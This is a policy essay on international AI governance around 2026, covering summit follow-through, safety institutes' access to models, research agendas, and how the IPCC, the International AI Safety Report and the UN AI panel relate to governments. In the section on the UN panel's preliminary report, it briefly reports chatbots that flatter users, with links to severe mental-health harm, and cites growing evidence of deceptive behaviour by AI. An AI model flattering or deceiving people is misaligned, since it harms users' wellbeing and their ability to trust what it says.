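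Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access beforehand. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share these models with the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's statement that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

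British ministers lobbied for a change. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called the outcome a win for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham.

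The annex left information sharing optional, so the United States didn't violate it. Britain could not complain of a broken promise and had to negotiate.

Britain has meanwhile put more effort into its arrangements with friendly governments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reproduces an October 2026 text in which Britain and Canada said they would share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They also said they would hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and explore staff swaps and coordinated tests. Few leading developers are based in either country, so pooling their expertise cannot solve the problem of access.

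### What Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi led to

Governments carried out the parts of the Bletchley agenda that a particular government was responsible for. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). South Korea and France hosted the next two summits as planned. No particular government was responsible for the research network that the delegations had resolved to support, and governments did little about it as a group until a smaller number of them took up the idea in Seoul.

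The Paris signatories had mostly welcomed projects that were about to launch, and several went ahead. The International Energy Agency opened an observatory on AI and energy in April 2025. Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, began at the summit with $400 million in promised funding from governments, foundations and companies. The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members released their first assessment in July 2026. But governments had already agreed to create the panel five months before Paris, in the Global Digital Compact.

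It is too early to judge what governments have done after the New Delhi declaration. At the summit, Singapore presented a network for AI in science, which its Ministry of Digital Development and Information said would act as "a connective layer across institutions and disciplines". In the declaration, the governments only took note of a similar project of their own, so they cannot be held to a date for it. A charter or platform that exists only as a web page would also satisfy the declaration.

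### Counting kept promises

Governments said in the Seoul annex that they intended to "report progress", but they didn't say to whom or when. The network has published its guide and test results, but FedScoop found that the American consortium had not made public any records of its meetings, goals or achievements.

In July 2026 the Partnership on AI, which brings together more than 150 companies, charities and universities, announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which may provide an outside check. The hub will track actions that come out of summits and will open to the public in spring 2027. Organisations will document their own actions, so the hub's organisers also plan a yearly independent report. Finlay, who runs the Partnership, said that the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof.

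Researchers have done this kind of checking for decades on summits of the G7 and the G20, the two main forums for large economies. The best known are the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto and its sister group for the G20. They pick a sample of promises from each summit, and analysts, many of them students, look for evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise fully or almost fully, 0 for partial progress and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite.

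The groups turn the average score *s* into a percentage with the formula (*s* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100. Their long-run averages are roughly 75% for the G7 and 70% for the G20. The formula is generous, since a government that makes some progress on every promise but completes none gets 50%. Two economists, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, scored the G7's economic promises from 1975 to 1989 on a similar scale from −1 to +1 and got an average of about 0.32. They concluded that governments had kept about a third of their promises. The groups' formula would turn the same score into 66%.

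The choice of promises also affects the result. Analysts need promises they can check, so they may leave out the vaguest ones. A modest promise counts as much as a demanding one. Analysts also rely heavily on public sources, which favours governments that issue many press releases. The most important problem is that a member can score +1 for something it was going to do anyway.

Under the Toronto method, most signatories of the Seoul annex would probably score high, since the leaders stated an ambition to develop a network and the network exists. Britain would get full marks for an institute it had founded before the summit. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with treaties because they rarely agree to anything that would require them to change much.

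### Who has used the Singapore Consensus?

A research agenda has influence if it leads an institute to change its plans or a funder to pay for work the funder would otherwise have neglected. A citation shows only that someone knew of the document and thought it worth mentioning.

There is little public evidence of influence. Teo mentioned offers of funding in May 2026 but didn't name the funders or the amounts. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on an OECD website, officials from IMDA, the agency that organises the meetings, hoped the Consensus could serve as a research roadmap, give South-East Asian countries a common language for cooperation, and encourage universities there to take up advanced safety research. They gave no example of a programme that had changed because of it.

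It is also hard to find a funding call that credits the Consensus, even in Singapore, which would be the obvious place for one. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offered local universities and research institutes money for projects that included making AI trustworthy. That aim fits the Consensus, but it would fit almost any document about AI safety. Similarities between the Consensus and Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a private funder's agenda that drew on experts in academia, industry and non-profits, may not show influence either. Groups that consult similar specialists will often list similar problems, even if neither has read the other's work.

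In the same speech, Teo also announced that Singapore is launching a scheme to accredit independent AI testers. The Consensus had recommended better support for outside audits, but Teo didn't link the scheme to the Consensus. She presented it as a way to help companies decide which testers to trust.

In July 2026, Finlay named the Consensus as one of several efforts that had been "largely moving in isolation" and needed to be connected. Her article shows that the Consensus has supporters in the debate around the UN, where she co-led a session on safe and trustworthy AI. But she is a listed contributor to the 2026 edition, so her recommendation is weak evidence that it has reached anyone new. Teo said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the scientists' discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue. That could eventually give the text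 an official audience.

Of the later documents, the 2025 Consensus most clearly shaped its own second edition. In the summary and introduction, Bengio and colleagues attributed the changes to growing misuse and more capable agents, but didn't say which of the 2025 priorities had since received funding. They still thought that investment in AI's capabilities was outpacing investment in safety, and asked public and private funders to speed up.

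Governments have also influenced scientists, since the Singapore Conference on AI drew on priorities from Britain's institute and America's NIST. This makes later similarities hard to interpret. For example, the 2026 Consensus gives advice on what testers should record that overlaps with the network's guide, finished the same month. The guide covers model settings, scoring and ways of drawing out abilities. Staff of several institutes contributed to the Consensus, so ideas could have travelled in either direction. But the guide mainly builds on a NIST draft, which is a more direct explanation.

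### Would it have happened anyway?

No one can observe what governments would have done without the Seoul annex, but the table allows a rough test of its effect, because some of the leaders' steps were under way before the summit and others were new. If the annex had caused governments to act, they should have made progress on the new steps too. They have made little progress on monitoring incidents, which was new, and the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, also new, came to nothing. This suggests that the leaders mostly wrote down what their officials were already doing.

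The joint exercises don't fit that explanation as well. Before the Seoul summit, the institutes cooperated in pairs. Within nine months of it, they had carried out two joint tests, the second with participants from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. Institutes with similar problems might have started joint testing anyway through more bilateral agreements, but it would probably have taken longer, and Kenya, which had no comparable agreement, might have been left out.

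After its launch, the network didn't need further summit texts to continue. Governments removed all mention of it from the draft Paris statement in January 2025, but the institutes still held their second exercise the next month and their third later that year. By then they had staff, budgets and a programme. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting under an administration that had refused to sign the Paris statement. So the annex probably mattered most at the beginning, when it gave officials a list of partners and a reason to arrange a first meeting.

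Better evidence would come from inside governments. A budget request that cites the annex would show an effect that dates alone can't, as would an official's account of a project that a ministry rejected before the summit and approved afterwards. Few governments publish either.

Government responses to the Singapore Consensus are harder to trace. It combines about a dozen existing agendas, all of which were available to funders without it. To trace a funder's programme to the Consensus with confidence, we would need to find a topic in the programme that appeared in the Consensus and nowhere else, but the Consensus was meant to collect topics that many researchers already supported.

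### What the institutes paid for

The largest clear example of research money from an institute is the Alignment Project, which Britain launched in July 2025. Alignment research aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. The project began with over £15 million, and the UK AI Security Institute later raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. The project's backers include Canada's institute, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. It offered up to £1 million per research project but has closed to applications, and the UK institute did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*).

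The project's subject was closest to those of the Bletchley Declaration and the Singapore Consensus. The Singapore Consensus came out only two months before the project started, which is very little time to design a programme and find partners. It also drew on the institute's own priorities, so Britain would very probably have funded this work without the Consensus.

The Seoul leaders didn't mention alignment in their annex. They asked for common methods and shared tests, and the institutes have spent much of their joint effort on those. Governments at the Paris and New Delhi summits asked for almost no safety research, but Britain didn't cut its programme. It signed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention alignment, while funding 60 alignment projects.

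The first money announced through the network went to synthetic content, which none of the Seoul leaders' seven steps covers. The scientists did include it in their research agenda, but for sexual abuse images they thought the main problem was getting companies to adopt existing methods, which is a job for regulators and can't be done with research grants.

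## Can scientists write a text that governments approve?

No government has formally accepted the Singapore scientists' list of topics, so a minister can ignore it without contradicting anything the government has said. Three other bodies tie scientists' texts more closely to governments. The oldest is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to the world's governments on climate science, and the other two deal with AI.

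| Body | Who writes | What governments control | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists from many countries | The questions, and every line of the summary | Six to seven years for a full set of reports |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair and more than 30 writers | Who advises the writers | About a year |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | The mandate and the appointments | A year, though the first report took four months |

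### How governments approve a climate summary

IPCC authors assess published research instead of doing new research. They work in three groups, the third of which covers ways to limit emissions. Governments help define the questions. Experts and officials then review the drafts, and the authors must respond to every comment, according to *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), a letter from the third group's co-chairs. That group's authors received more than 38,000 comments on their 2014 report.

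The report ran to over 2,000 pages, so the authors also wrote a Summary for Policymakers. That April, 107 governments met in Berlin to go through the summary line by line. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the meeting in close detail. A co-chair or a lead author introduced each part. Delegates proposed changes, and the authors in the room explained the evidence and said whether they could accept the new wording. When delegates could not agree, the co-chairs sent the passage to a contact group, a smaller meeting that tried to agree on wording and bring it back.

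As at an AI summit, governments approved the wording without a vote, and one objection could hold up a sentence. But the authors also had to agree, so governments could not simply add a claim that the evidence contradicted.

Governments "approve" the summary but only "accept" the full report, which means they do not negotiate its wording. Raman (2014) noted in *IPCC’s new mitigation report delivers stark warning for action* that many developing countries attached conditions and reservations even to their acceptance.

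### The figures that governments removed

Figures in the Berlin draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how much each group emitted. The scientists said income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. They had chosen four groups so that countries within each group would be similar and the groups clearly different from one another.

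A contact group argued about the figures for three days. Some developing countries, mainly those in the World Bank's middle- and high-income groups, objected that the categories had nothing to do with climate and that sorting countries by income at a single date gave biased results. They suggested grouping countries as developed or developing, or by region. The authors answered that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions had stayed low.

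The objectors were open about their political worry that figures showing emissions by current income would draw attention away from what rich countries had emitted in the past. Governments were preparing to negotiate the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and negotiators would quote the summary. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* cites newspaper reports that developing countries thought the graphs would let industrialised countries reframe the debate over who should bear the burden.

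The authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote and keep four similar groups, but several countries refused. On the Friday evening, the co-chairs told the meeting that the contact group had failed and proposed deleting four figures, three that used the income groups and one that grouped countries by region. The delegates could not agree on replacement text either. The authors themselves then proposed cutting the related paragraphs, because phrases like "some other countries" added nothing.

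Some delegations still wanted to tell readers which chapters of the full report covered the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those opposed, and the meeting removed the two chapter references.

Deleting the figures also removed a comparison between the emissions produced within a country and those caused by making the goods it consumes. Many delegates regretted losing it. Some of the objecting countries might have found it useful, because it would have attributed part of their factories' emissions to foreign buyers.

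### The authors' complaints and the co-chairs' defence

Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, complained about another part of the same summary. Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation. Delegates reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the final Friday, and an hour later a contact group started work on it with two hours to finish. The group deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. It cut some sentences because one or two countries disliked them.

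Several of the delegates, perhaps most, were themselves climate negotiators. Stavins saw an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" in asking them to approve a critical assessment of research on agreements they had negotiated. He blamed the procedure, not the people, writing that it "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". He wanted the IPCC to direct the public to the documents that governments had not edited. In a follow-up post in Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he protested that some of the press had turned his criticism of one section into an attack on the whole process.

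The co-chairs defended the result in a reply to Stavins that the IPCC published. They pointed out that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the deletions had not changed the chapters or the longer Technical Summary. They conceded that scientists would have liked governments to agree on much more, but still considered the summary scientifically credible.

Both points are true, but neither fully answers the complaint. The authors' agreement shows that the remaining sentences are sound, but not that the authors were content with what was missing. In the dispute over income, they had proposed the last cuts only after every alternative had failed. The deleted results survive in the chapters, but at least five governments kept their location out of the summary. Far more people read the summary than the chapters, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that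 compared the summary with a leaked draft, called it the most visible part of the report.

Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, was more critical a few months later. He still said no when asked whether the summary *for* policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers, according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He added that the IPCC risked becoming less relevant to policy unless it found a way to present assessments of climate policies in summaries that governments would approve.

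Other disputes came before and after this one. In the 1990s, some authors dissociated themselves from a summary after delegates changed a passage on how economists put a value on human life in different countries. In 2022 The New Republic compared the next mitigation summary with the full report of nearly 3,000 pages and found that the summary had hardly any direct language about phasing out coal, oil and gas.

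Governments can all rely on the text in negotiations because each has already accepted it. The scientists volunteer years of work but give up control over the part that most people will read. The IPCC does not set research priorities. Its authors point out gaps in the evidence, but governments do not approve a list of what to study next.

### The International AI Safety Report: advisers without a veto

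The governments at Bletchley asked for a report on AI risks but did not ask to approve it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, explain at the front who decides what it says. Specialists comment on early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a full draft. The nominees give "technical feedback only". The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content.

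A nominee can be a government employee. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Liming Zhu as its representative, and he is a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency. He could tell the writers that a paragraph was wrong, but they did not need his consent to publish it.

Britain has more influence than the other governments, though not over the findings. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat came from the UK AI Security Institute, and the British government owns the copyright. Its AI minister wrote a foreword, as did India's IT minister.

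Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and Britain but not the United States, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The first edition, a year earlier, had named the US Department of Commerce. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the content or were avoiding international texts in general.

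At the IPCC, a government that dislikes a finding has good reason to stay and object, because its objection can change the text. American officials had no such power over the AI report, and when they withdrew, the other governments did not have to remove any text to keep them involved.

The 29 governments have agreed to less than IPCC members have. The writers state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A minister can therefore cite some of its findings and ignore others. Governments get a recent assessment that they can use without having to defend it, but they cannot hold one another to it.

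The writers, in turn, make no policy recommendations. In 2026 they also narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's work. They left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. The narrower scope makes the report more useful to a safety institute and probably less useful to a government concerned mainly with the omitted subjects.

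Like the IPCC, the writers report findings and gaps in the evidence without ranking the gaps. The Singapore scientists set priorities themselves, using the first edition as a starting point for their research agenda.

### A vote on the members of the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI in 2025, after long arguments about how much control governments should have over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the arguments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to guide the panel on administrative and governance matters and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel.

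The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments also limited the UN's role to administrative and logistical support, because its agencies compete with one another for money and mandates.

The states could not agree on detailed rules for the UN's AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution without them. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how authors prepare reports, but the UN's AI experts had to write their own. Britain urged them to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

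The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The secretary-general had proposed 40 people after three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

Such appointments can pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result:

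- **In favour:** 117 countries
- **Against:** the United States and Paraguay
- **Abstaining:** Tunisia and Ukraine

The other 72 members of the Assembly did not record a position. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, because of his reported links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Mexico regretted that the vote covered the list of experts as a whole.

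This vote may help explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which endorsed the panel. The vote came a year after Paris, though, so it is only suggestive evidence of what officials thought then. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed later in February 2026, does not mention the panel or the Dialogue.

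Governments can still influence a panel whose text they don't approve. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias such reports, using government comments on a recent IPCC summary as evidence. Appointing experts "in a personal capacity" doesn't remove those ties, but it does mean that nobody can openly instruct the experts.

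### The panel's first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The panel first met in March 2026. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres gave it a few months to settle its working methods and deliver an assessment, and it published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Bengio, who leads both AI reports.

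The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI. Its central warning, according to the panel's web page on the report, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report finds that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, and it documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

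Bengio said more bluntly in the press release that, with growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Five days after publication, the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel presented its findings in plenary to give delegates a common scientific starting point before they discussed access to AI, safety and human rights. Brookings reported that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Its delegate spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

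It is hard to tell how much the report changed the discussion. Several participants in a Brookings meeting later that month thought it had widened the UN's attention beyond helping countries build their own capacity to include safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract. Some noticed agreement between the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, but that agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio had a leading role in both. The two reports even have the same main dilemma, that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

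The panel's independence is also in dispute. In a commentary that Brookings lists, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued that the preliminary report "does not establish" it. They published the piece on the second day of the Dialogue or just after, almost as soon as governments had received the report.

The panel gives governments an assessment by experts from every region, which matters to countries that had no part in the Seoul leaders' texts or the Singapore Consensus. Its members make no recommendations and have much less time for review than the IPCC allows. Like the other two bodies, they assess existing research and don't tell funders what to pay for. They are planning briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work, and their next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel's term runs until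 2029, but the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after the New York session.

### Does approval create ownership or remove results?

Supporters of the IPCC's method say that governments act more readily on a text they helped to make. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck writes that approval makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content, but she adds that the practice deserves a closer look. Approved sentences also appear in ministers' speeches, the press and UN documents, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the final stage.

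In Berlin, governments accepted some findings they disliked. The scientists had written that burning fossil fuels accounted for 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and use a longer period. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, warned against suppressing facts, and Russia, Britain and France were among those who agreed. The final sentence attributes about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010, to fossil fuels and industrial processes together. Saudi Arabia got the longer period but approved a sentence that names fossil fuels.

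Several developing countries also tried to remove the finding that keeping warming below two degrees would probably require emissions cuts of 40% to 70% by 2050. The finding stayed in after the scientists added figures for other scenarios, so the approval process does not always remove what governments find unwelcome.

The results that were cut were mostly about the governments themselves. Authors had sorted countries into groups that could matter in the next negotiation, or assessed agreements that the delegates had worked on. A government can accept a worrying global total more easily than a chart that puts it among the countries expected to do more.

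That would be a serious problem for AI, because some of the most important facts concern the United States and China. If the UN panel's report had needed line-by-line approval, the figures for the two countries' computing power would have been obvious targets, and one objection could have removed them. The United States, which opposed the panel altogether, could have vetoed its findings.

It is also hard to observe whether governments feel ownership of a text they have approved. The United States approved the 2014 summary along with the other governments and has since left the Paris climate agreement twice. Approval may stop a government from disputing the evidence in a negotiation, but it doesn't keep the government in the agreement that follows.

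Governments seem to feel even less ownership of a text they support more loosely. In his foreword to the AI Safety Report, the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments by developers to act if a model crosses them. The declaration from the New Delhi summit, which his government hosted about two weeks later, included neither.
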